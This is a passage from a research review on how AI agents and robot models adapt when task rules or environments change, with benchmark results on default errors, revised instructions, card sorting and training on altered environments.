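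The agent can also sometimes undo the change, whereas a model asked to add in base 9 can't turn the question back into a base-10 one. In the archive task, one GPT-5.4-mini run switched off the hidden setting, and the usual command worked again. In another task, GPT-OSS-120B deleted a line that stopped the package installer from searching for packages. The terminal tests also don't check whether the agent understood the description.

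### Tools with new names

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran something closer to a changed-rule test in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*. They renamed the tools in 16 simulated environments and gave the agents the new names in the prompt, with a full description of each tool. The tools worked as before, so the agents only had to use the new names.

AgentLM-14b's developers had trained it on recordings of successful runs with the old tool names. In one environment, a simulated online shop called WebShop, it scored 61.2 with those names, 4.4 when the new names were synonyms, and 3.1 when they were meaningless symbols. In case studies, some of the trained agents made default errors by repeatedly calling tools by their old names.

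The new names didn't make the shop harder for every model. The score of GPT-3.5, a comparison model without this training, rose from 46.0 to 56.4 with synonyms and to 50.5 with symbols. But GPT-5-mini, another comparison model, fell from 36.2 to 1.3 with symbols, so training on recorded runs can't be the only cause of such failures.

### From noticing to revising

To see where agents went wrong after an unstated change, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read each run and label the stages the agent reached. An agent *recognises* a change when it treats the evidence as unexpected. It *diagnoses* the change when it identifies the cause well enough to guide a response, and *revises* its strategy when a new method gets past the obstacle.

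| Stage reached, % of runs | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5 | 55.3 |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5 | 47.1 |

Grok and GPT-5.5 recognised the change about equally often, so a failure to notice it can't explain why Grok did so much worse. Grok more often kept trying what had already failed, which is the closest thing in this study to a default error. It repeated a failed approach, or tried a trivial variation of it, at least once in 40.7% of its runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After one such step, Grok's next step was another repeat 45% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5.

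The same model can respond well in one run and badly in another. In one task, agents had to start a server in the background, but the altered environment blocked `nohup`, the command they normally used. One GPT-5.4-mini run read the log, identified `nohup` as the problem and started the server without it. Another run of the same model kept using `nohup` in its launch commands and never got the server working.

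Even GPT-5.5 sometimes detected a problem without solving it. In one run of the log-counting task, it treated its counts of zero as suspicious, repeated the search and reported zeros anyway. GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw contents of the files, found the new encoding and got the right counts of 4, 3 and 8.

The comparison between GPT-5.5 and Grok has some weaknesses. Grok ran without reasoning, while GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort, so the difference may come from the reasoning setting as much as from the models. "Revised" counts only new methods that worked, so Grok may have tried a different strategy in more than 47.1% of its runs. GPT-5.5 also judged both its own runs and Grok's, with access to the final result of each.

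*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that agents don't always act on useful information they see. The researchers put a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment. On a set of terminal tasks, the solution was a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder. The three models they tested saw the file in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%.

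The contrast was greater on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps. The help text described a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". The agents saw this text in more than 90% of runs and used the command in fewer than 7%.

A model judged the runs in which agents left a ready-made solution unused. Ignoring the solution isn't necessarily a mistake, because an agent might suspect a trap or prefer to do the work itself, but the judge found no run in which the agent avoided it out of suspicion. Although the information appeared in the output, the agent's reasoning usually didn't mention the solution at all. These agents therefore stopped at an earlier stage than Grok often did.

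### Does more reasoning help?

Singh and colleagues ran three of the models at several levels of reasoning effort. This table shows their success after an unstated change on the main test set, in percent, and their loss compared with the original environment, in percentage points:

| Model | Success, low effort | Success, medium | Success, high | Loss, low effort | Loss, medium | Loss, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
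| GPT-5.4-mini | 41.5 | 53.8 | 61.9 | 44.0 | 37.6 | 32.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.2 | 29.4 | 35.3 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 72.7 | 74.7 | 70.8 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 21.0 |

More reasoning clearly helped GPT-5.4-mini adapt. GPT-OSS-120B also succeeded more often after a change, but the gap between its success rates on the original and changed tasks shrank by only 4 points because its success rate on the original tasks also rose, from 75.0% to 84.2%. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and slightly worse at high effort.

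Engländer and colleagues found a similar benefit in their terminal tasks. GPT-OSS-120B used the ready-made solution in 11% of runs at low effort and 37% at high effort.

These results are more favourable to reasoning than those of Jang and colleagues, whose models did worse on altered puzzles with thinking switched on. This may be because an agent in a terminal often gets an error when a command no longer works, while a model that misreads the rabbit puzzle gets no sign of its mistake. No study has tested this explanation directly.

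### Robots that repeat the task they know

A test for robots directly counts default errors, which most of the studies so far count only indirectly or not at all. It covers vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Developers often train these models on demonstrations of only a few tasks in each scene, so a model can learn to associate the scene with a task and make little use of the instruction.

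For a test called LIBERO-CF, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, took simulated scenes from a standard set of robot tasks, LIBERO, and wrote new instructions that a robot could carry out in the same scenes. There are 50 new tasks, and each model attempted each one 50 times. The researchers measured how often the robot completed the new task and how often it completed the task that it had learned in that scene, in percent:

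| Model | Completed the new task | Completed the old task instead |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| π0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| X-VLA | 13.8 | 39.3 |

The last column directly measures default errors in action. π0.5 made these errors more than four times as often as it completed the new task.

A lack of skill may explain some of the low scores in the middle column, since the new tasks included objects the models hadn't seen during training on these scenes. But it doesn't explain why the robots so often completed the old task instead. In 15 of the scenes, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the old task required. Average success on the new tasks rose from 20% to 40% for the three models tested, so the familiar object had evidently been causing them to fail at tasks they could do.

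The models could even do many of the original tasks without instructions. OpenVLA-OFT completed 69.1% of them and π0.5 completed 51.7%, compared with about 97% each with instructions. In one group of tasks, the scene was always the same, so only the instruction showed what to do. Without it, both models completed only about 10% of these tasks. A high score on the standard tasks is therefore weak evidence that a robot follows instructions.

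The same pattern appeared on a real robot arm. Fang and colleagues placed three identical cups in a row and trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. The robot went for the middle cup in 8 of 10 attempts when told to pick up the left one, and in 7 of 10 when told to pick up the right one. In another scene, the robot had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When told to move only the apple, it often moved the banana as well.

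LIBERO-CF differs from a changed-rule test because the new instruction asks for a different task rather than the same task under a new convention. It also has no separate check that the model understood the instruction, so some errors may come from misunderstanding it.

Fang and colleagues reduced the errors without retraining the original model. They calculated one movement with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerated the difference:

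$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

When ω is 1, the robot moves as it normally would with the instruction, and higher values give the instruction more influence. Tests on π0.5 used an ω of 1.5, and in the best version a separately trained model generated the movement without being given the instruction. Success on the new tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, while completions of the old tasks fell from 60.9% to 36.2%. Many default errors remained, and very high values of ω made the robot's movements less accurate.

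### Training on changed environments

Lin and colleagues varied the stated rules during training, and Singh and colleagues tried something similar with unstated changes. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, by reinforcement learning on sets of 8,000 terminal environments. One set contained only ordinary tasks. In the other two, half of the environments had unstated changes. These are the results on the main test set, in percent:

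| Training | Original environment | Unstated change | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 | 29.2 |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9 | 11.1 | 45.8 |
| Ordinary tasks, plus altered versions of other tasks | 56.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 |
| The same tasks in ordinary and altered versions | 59.8 | 29.5 | 30.4 |

Ordinary training improved performance mainly in unchanged environments. Adding altered environments to the training more than doubled the success rate after a change the agent wasn't told about, without meaningfully reducing performance on the original tasks. Success also rose in a larger model, Qwen3-14B, from 24.6% to 35.5%.

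Qwen3-8B also improved without training in altered environments. A different method, which uses only ordinary tasks but also teaches the model to predict the terminal's output, raised its success rate under an unstated change to 26.3%. Success in the original environment rose to 68.7%, so the loss was still large, at 42.4 points.

Singh and colleagues also had the model label the purpose of each command during training as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. With these labels, success after an unstated change rose from 29.5% to 37.9%. Rewarding particular patterns of labels and commands added little. One such reward, for trying new fixes after a diagnosis, lowered success to 25.1%. The model much more often followed failures with commands labelled as diagnosis or revision, but it also ran many more commands that failed.

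The same pipeline produced the training and test changes, so it is unclear how well the improvement would carry over to other kinds of change. On a harder set of tasks, also altered by the pipeline, the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate after an unstated change rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

Other training experiments had mixed results. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) reports that training in imperfect environments improved agents' performance in disturbed environments and on standard tests. But Engländer and colleagues tried three kinds of extra training, including one in which files disappeared and returned during a run. None of them made agents more likely to use the solutions they found.

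Variety in training may also leave some shortcuts intact. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, point out that an agent trained with many tool names can learn to handle renaming but still choose tools by their position in a list. They therefore showed the agent two versions of each tool list and trained it to give equivalent tools the same probability in both. Kinds of change absent from training reduced the agent's accuracy by nearly 25%, and the extra training recovered 10.5%.

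One or two demonstrations of each alternative task helped a robot model succeed much more often. Fang and colleagues trained the model, π0.5, on 20 demonstrations of each usual task, then tested it on four alternative tasks with 10 attempts at each. It succeeded in 3 of the 40 attempts with no demonstrations of the alternatives, 8 with one demonstration of each, and 22 with two.

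## Rules that change partway through a task

Changed-rule tests differ in whether anyone tells the model about the change and whether the new rule applies from the start or takes effect partway through the task.

| | Holds from the start | Arrives midway |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated** | Sums in base 9; programs with swapped operators | An instruction that the user revises during the work |
| **Unstated** | A terminal task in an altered environment, with the usual instructions | A sorting rule or a tool that changes without notice |

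Most changed-rule tests belong in the top-left cell. An agent on a long task can face all four situations, and the two in the right column add difficulties that a single question about base 9 doesn't have.

### An example with twelve orders

Suppose an agent is totalling twelve orders of 100 each. The rule is to add 20% tax and then take 10 off, so each order costs 110. After the sixth order, the user tells the agent to take the 10 off before tax from now on, so each remaining order costs (100 − 10) × 1.2 = 108.

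| What the agent does | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the change from the seventh order | 6 × 110 + 6 × 108 | 1,308 (correct) |
| Ignores the change | 12 × 110 | 1,320 |
| Follows the change, then reverts from the tenth order | 9 × 110 + 3 × 108 | 1,314 |
| Applies the change to every order | 12 × 108 | 1,296 |

Both rules take one subtraction and one multiplication, so the new one is no harder. But the old rule is still in the context (the text the model reads before each step), and the agent's first six orders are worked examples of it. The agent also has to keep applying the new rule for six orders without a reminder.

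"From now on" also means that the first six orders, which are already finished, stay as they are. If the user had instead been correcting a mistake, the agent would have to redo them, and the right total would be 1,296.

A wrong total doesn't always show what went wrong. An agent that overlooks the change until the tenth order also gets 1,314. Checking the price of each order would distinguish the two mistakes. A user who sees only the total may not notice either one, since 1,314 is within half a percent of the right answer.

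### Instructions revised during a conversation

*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) measured how often small models go back to a rule the user withdrew. In conversations of four to eight turns, a simulated user added, changed and withdrew formatting rules, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, and programs checked every reply.

In 240 of these conversations, Llama-3.1-8B followed 79% of the rules in force. The share it followed fell from 89% in the first turn to 65% in the eighth. It also followed 11% of the rules the user had withdrawn or replaced. Some of this was coincidence, but the researchers counted only rules that an ordinary reply would satisfy less than 5% of the time.

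In a second set of 300 conversations, Llama followed 13.0% of the old rules in ordinary conversation and 14.8% when a program gave it an up-to-date list of the rules in force. The rate rose to 38.0% when the list also named the old rules under a heading that told the model not to follow them. Mentioning an old rule, even to forbid it, can evidently make the model more likely to follow it. This suggests that, for the twelve orders, plainly stating the new rule might be safer than reminding the model to stop using the old one.

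The models could also keep track of the rules without obeying them. Varshney and Yadav trained Llama to write out the current and withdrawn rules before each reply. On familiar kinds of rules, its lists were exactly right in 92% of turns, yet it followed 25.8% of the old rules, compared with 11.0% before training. Training on examples of good replies had made the model better at following rules in general, including the withdrawn ones. A further round of training, which mostly paired a reply that followed an old rule with a better one that didn't, cut the rate to 4.2%. (This came at a price. On a standard test of following instructions, the model's score fell from 72.5% to 66.0%.)

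In changed-rule tests, a model that passes the comprehension check may still give the default answer. Similarly, the trained Llama listed the rules correctly, which is a kind of comprehension check, but still relapsed. However, Varshney and Yadav tested only two models, both small and several years behind the frontier, and they acknowledge that stronger models may rarely relapse.

Newer instructions can also have an advantage. In *SWE-IF* (2025), models wrote code under up to five instructions. They followed the first instruction best when all of them came at once, and the latest one best when they came one at a time. They did slightly better overall when the instructions came one at a time. But a model can adopt a revision and still mention what it replaced. *AFVE-Bench* (2026) measures this in replies such as an invoice that charges 108 and describes the discount as "after tax".

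### Web agents with changing requirements

*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 181 tasks on websites and revised the user's request partway through. A user might ask for a daytime flight, then switch to an overnight one after the agent has found some results. Some revisions added a requirement, some replaced one, and some replaced one only if a condition was met, such as a price difference of more than $150.

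The five models, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, met every requirement in 28% to 43% of the tasks. The tasks were hard anyway, so the revisions may not explain the low scores. To isolate the effect of timing, Zhang and colleagues took 30 tasks whose revisions only added requirements and also ran them with every requirement stated at the start. Introducing requirements in stages raised the score in 32% of model-task pairs, lowered it in 28% and left it unchanged in 40%, so timing alone did not consistently hurt performance. The comparison excluded the harder case, in which a new requirement contradicts an old one.

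An agent's first response to a revision only weakly predicted whether it would satisfy the revised requirements. The agents responded appropriately in the first few steps after a revision 67% to 69% of the time. Depending on the model, they satisfied 59% to 72% of the revised requirements after a good first response and 47% to 70% after a poor one. In one failure, an agent correctly worked out that a cheaper option had become acceptable but then chose the more expensive one.

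Zhang and colleagues also tried several ways of handling a revision, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a subset of the tasks. They could rewrite all the instructions so far as one request, clear the record of the agent's earlier steps, or reset the browser as well:

| When a revision arrives | Requirements met (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 64.7 | 50.3 |
| Rewrite the instructions | 71.8 | 44.9 |
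| Clear the history | 64.8 | 53.6 |
| Clear the history and rewrite the instructions | 66.3 | 52.8 |
| Clear the history and reset the browser | 58.6 | 59.7 |
| Clear the history, reset the browser and rewrite the instructions | 52.5 | 61.5 |

Clearing the agent's old steps made no difference to the share of requirements met. It should have helped if those steps were pulling the agent back to the old request. The old steps may have done no harm, or the useful information in them may have offset the harm. Resetting the browser lowered the score, probably because the agent had to repeat work and sometimes ran out of steps.

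The results come from one model, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also judged whether the agents had met the requirements, including in its own runs. Still, the results support giving the agent one clean statement of the current request and letting it keep its work.

### Card sorting

Psychologists have tested people on unannounced rule changes since the 1940s. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number. They are told only whether each match is correct, not which feature counts. After a run of correct matches, the rule changes without notice. Continuing to sort by the old rule is called perseveration. It is much like a default error, except that the default comes from the last few minutes of practice.

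Early results for language models conflicted. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reported that every model it tested was far less accurate than people, and that they did not improve with more turns under a new rule. A month later, *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reported the opposite for models that can read images.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave the test to ten models and 11 people. In the harder version, background colour was a fourth possible rule, and the rule changed after five correct matches in a row, for up to eight rules or 96 guesses. The score for each rule is five divided by the number of guesses needed, or zero for an unfinished rule. Even a very good sorter can't expect a score of 1, because an unannounced change usually leads to at least one wrong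 guess. Taking six guesses for every rule would give 0.83.

These are some of the results when the cards were described in text:

| Model | Score | Rules completed (of 8) | Guesses to complete the first rule | Choices following a ruled-out rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 8.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| o4-mini | 0.79 | 8.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.77 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 0.7 |
| GLM-4.5V | 0.31 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 68.0 |
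| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.23 | 3.3 | 9.7 | 50.5 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.10 | 0.9 | 63.1 | 21.4 |

People who could see their earlier moves, as the models could, averaged 0.83. Seven of the ten models completed all eight rules and almost never returned to a rule that the feedback had eliminated.

GLM-4.5V completed the first rule as quickly as GPT-5 but then got stuck, which makes it the clearest case of trouble with switching rules. GLM-4.6V needed 63 guesses to complete even one rule, so its low score is little evidence of how well it switches.

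When the cards were shown as pictures instead of text, o4-mini's score fell to 0.28, and 35% of its choices followed a rule that had already been ruled out. Since the sorting rules were the same, much of this probably came from difficulty reading the cards. The good results also depend on help from the prompt, which lists every possible rule and warns that an incorrect answer may mean the rule has changed, and on feedback after every guess.

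### Tools that stop working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) turned card sorting into a tool-use problem. The agent handled scheduling requests for 90 turns and had three groups of tools that did the same job under different names. Only one group worked at a time. The working group changed after turn 15 and could change again after turns 40 and 65. The only sign of a change was that calls began to fail.

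At turn 40, Ye copied each session and continued it in three ways: with no change, with a return to the group that had worked first, and with a switch to a group that had never worked. Because the copies share the same first 40 turns, differences between them can be put down to the change. This table shows the percentage of turns in which the agent then completed the task:

| Model | No change | Back to the first group | To a new group |
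|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 100 | 87 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100 | 99 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94 | 75 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 74 | 39 |

Every model did worse after the switch to a new group, but GPT-5.5 declined the least, largely because it hedged. Only a quarter of its tool calls went to the new working group, and in about half of its turns it called all three groups. Calling all three is a reasonable precaution when an extra call has little downside, but it wouldn't help with the twelve orders, where the agent has to commit to one price.

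Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. Without this instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to call the working group in 18% of turns after the working group changed, and DeepSeek failed in 36%. With it, both rates fell to zero. MiMo's rate rose from 34% to 44%, and Gemini's fell only from 61% to 52%. So GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could adapt once they were given a policy, but MiMo and Gemini had trouble even carrying it out.

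### AdaExploreBench

In card sorting and in Ye's test, each failure is fairly direct evidence that the rule has changed. Wang and colleagues made the evidence harder to interpret in AdaExploreBench. In each of its 256 episodes, the agent handles 96 cases from a field such as finance or healthcare, in 12 batches of eight. Each case has eight pieces of information, and the agent chooses among four actions, from mildest to strongest. A hidden rule determines which action is best.

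Before each batch, the agent can invent up to 16 test cases and see how well every action would do. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. One factor that used to matter is replaced by another. A second factor reverses its effect, so a high value that used to call for stronger action now calls for milder action.

The score gives partial credit for near misses. Random choices earn 0 on average and perfect ones earn 100. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3, GPT-6 Sol 61.9 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 52.9, while the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 8.1.

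Six of the eight models had learned enough of the first rule that changing it could lower their scores. In the first batch after the change, their scores fell by an average of 26.9 points. The scores recovered only partly and were still 7 to 19 points below their pre-change level in the last two batches.

Wang and colleagues also ran episodes in which the rule stayed the same. The average score was only 6.2 points higher in these episodes, so learning a hidden rule, even a fixed one, accounted for much of the difficulty. DeepSeek gained the most, at 14.7 points. GPT-6 Sol hardly gained, which is surprising given how much accuracy the models lost right after a rule change.

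The agents also had to say which factors mattered and in which direction, once just before the change and once at the end. In 36% of the episodes analysed for this, an agent gave the same description both times. For GPT-6 Luna, the figure was 66%.

Agents found reversed factors harder to spot than replaced ones. In 17.7% of episodes, they fully identified the replacement but missed the reversal, while in only 4.1% they identified the reversal but missed the replacement. Similarly, in the program tests, most models coped better with unfamiliar symbols than with familiar operators whose meanings had been swapped. However, to recognise a reversal, an agent must also have correctly identified the factor's original direction.

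More testing didn't necessarily help. When Wang and colleagues forced the agents to run test cases before every batch, the average number of distinct test cases rose from 34 to 54, but scores fell by 2 points. The choice of test cases seems to have mattered more. Most of the stronger models described the rule change better in episodes where they repeated an old test case after the change. A repeated case is informative because any difference in the result must come from the rule.

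In the standard version, finished cases disappear from the agent's context, leaving only the scores and the agent's own test cases. Keeping the finished cases in view raised the average score by 9.4 points, even though the earlier ones reflected the old rule. Qwen3.8-27B, however, did worse with them in view and ran far fewer tests of its own, so it may have relied on outdated evidence.

### Stored experience as a source of defaults

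Some agents save records of past work and retrieve them for later tasks. An agent that had saved the first six orders as examples might retrieve them next month and charge 110, even though its new instructions don't mention the old rule. Saved records can then act like a prior, even though the tendency doesn't come from training.

Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, call this problem false memory, meaning experience that served an agent well on past tasks but leads to much worse results on a new one. They say it can arise when the agent has learned a coincidental pattern, when its surroundings have changed, or when new information contradicts what it stored. For example, a driving system with experience only of American roads may fail in Britain.

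The agent's answers don't always reveal the problem, so Tran and colleagues look at the model's internal state just before it answers. Suppose the memory holds $N$ solved tasks. For each task $i$, they take that task out of the memory and record the model's state twice: $a_i$ when it faces the question from that task, and $b_i$ when it faces a question about a changed situation. The average shift is

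$$\text{shift} = \frac{(b_1 - a_1) + (b_2 - a_2) + \dots + (b_N - a_N)}{N}$$

Both states in each pair come with the same remaining memories, so the difference between them comes from the change of question.

Whether a large shift is good depends on the case. The shift should be small when a skill ought to carry over, such as keeping a car under control, but too small a shift is a warning sign when the new situation calls for a different answer, as with the orders.

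The method separated false memories from sound ones fairly well. Given one of each, it would rank the false one as more suspect 76% to 97% of the time, depending on the type, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that stored experience leaves a measurable trace inside the model, but it doesn't measure how often that experience causes working agents to make mistakes. The method also needs access to the model's internals and someone to specify which situations should change the answer.

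### From one-off tests to agents

A gap on base-9 sums could understate how much trouble an agent will have when a rule changes partway through a task. That gap mostly reflects habits from training, whereas the habit in the twelve orders forms during the job. A model could therefore show no gap on a one-off test and still drift back to 110. GLM-4.5V's card sorting shows that a model can pick up one rule quickly and then fail to switch to another.

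Rare lapses also add up over the many steps of a long job, as they did in long programs. In one-off tests, the rule appears right beside the question, while an agent may have to act on an instruction from many steps ago.

It is less clear whether an agent's old steps reinforce the old rule. The experiments with flipped labels showed that examples in a prompt can override the usual meaning of a word, and six orders finished under the old rule could act as examples in the same way. Naming withdrawn rules also made Llama follow them more. But clearing the history didn't help the web agent meet more requirements, and seeing old cases helped most models in AdaExploreBench. One possible explanation is that restating the old rule only encourages the agent to use it, while a record of old work also contains information the agent needs.

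**Feedback and code** could mean that the gap overstates the problem. Feedback helped the best models switch sorting rules after very few mistakes, but models have to receive it and be able to interpret it easily. The orders example includes no feedback that 110 is wrong, and in AdaExploreBench, agents could tell from falling scores that something had changed, but not what.

Using code would change the kind of mistake the agent makes. If it calculates each price with a short program, it has to change only one line after the sixth order, and the program won't return to the old rule at the tenth. But if the agent forgets to change that line, it gets every remaining order wrong. If it reruns the corrected program on the whole list, it applies the new rule to the first six orders too and gets 1,296.

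Telling the model about the change also helps, and in the terminal tests it restored most of the success lost to the change. Revised instructions are therefore a milder problem than silent changes, at least for capable models.

A one-off test is more informative when a model fails than when it passes. A model that can't follow a rule stated at the start probably won't follow it midway either, unless it gets feedback or tools that the test didn't include. A pass shows only that the model can apply the rule. When a rule changes midway, the model also has to notice the change, drop the old rule and keep to the new one.

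None of these studies tested the same models both with a conflicting rule given from the start and with one introduced midway, which would measure the difference directly. A simple version of this test could use the twelve orders. One group of runs would use the new rule from the start, and another would switch to it after six orders. Other groups would also switch, but with either the old instruction or the finished orders removed from the context, to show which of them makes the agent return to the old rule. Half the runs should start with the 10 off before tax and switch the other way, in case one rule is more familiar. Varying the number of orders before the switch would show whether longer practice makes the old rule harder to abandon, as it did for people in the water-jar experiments.
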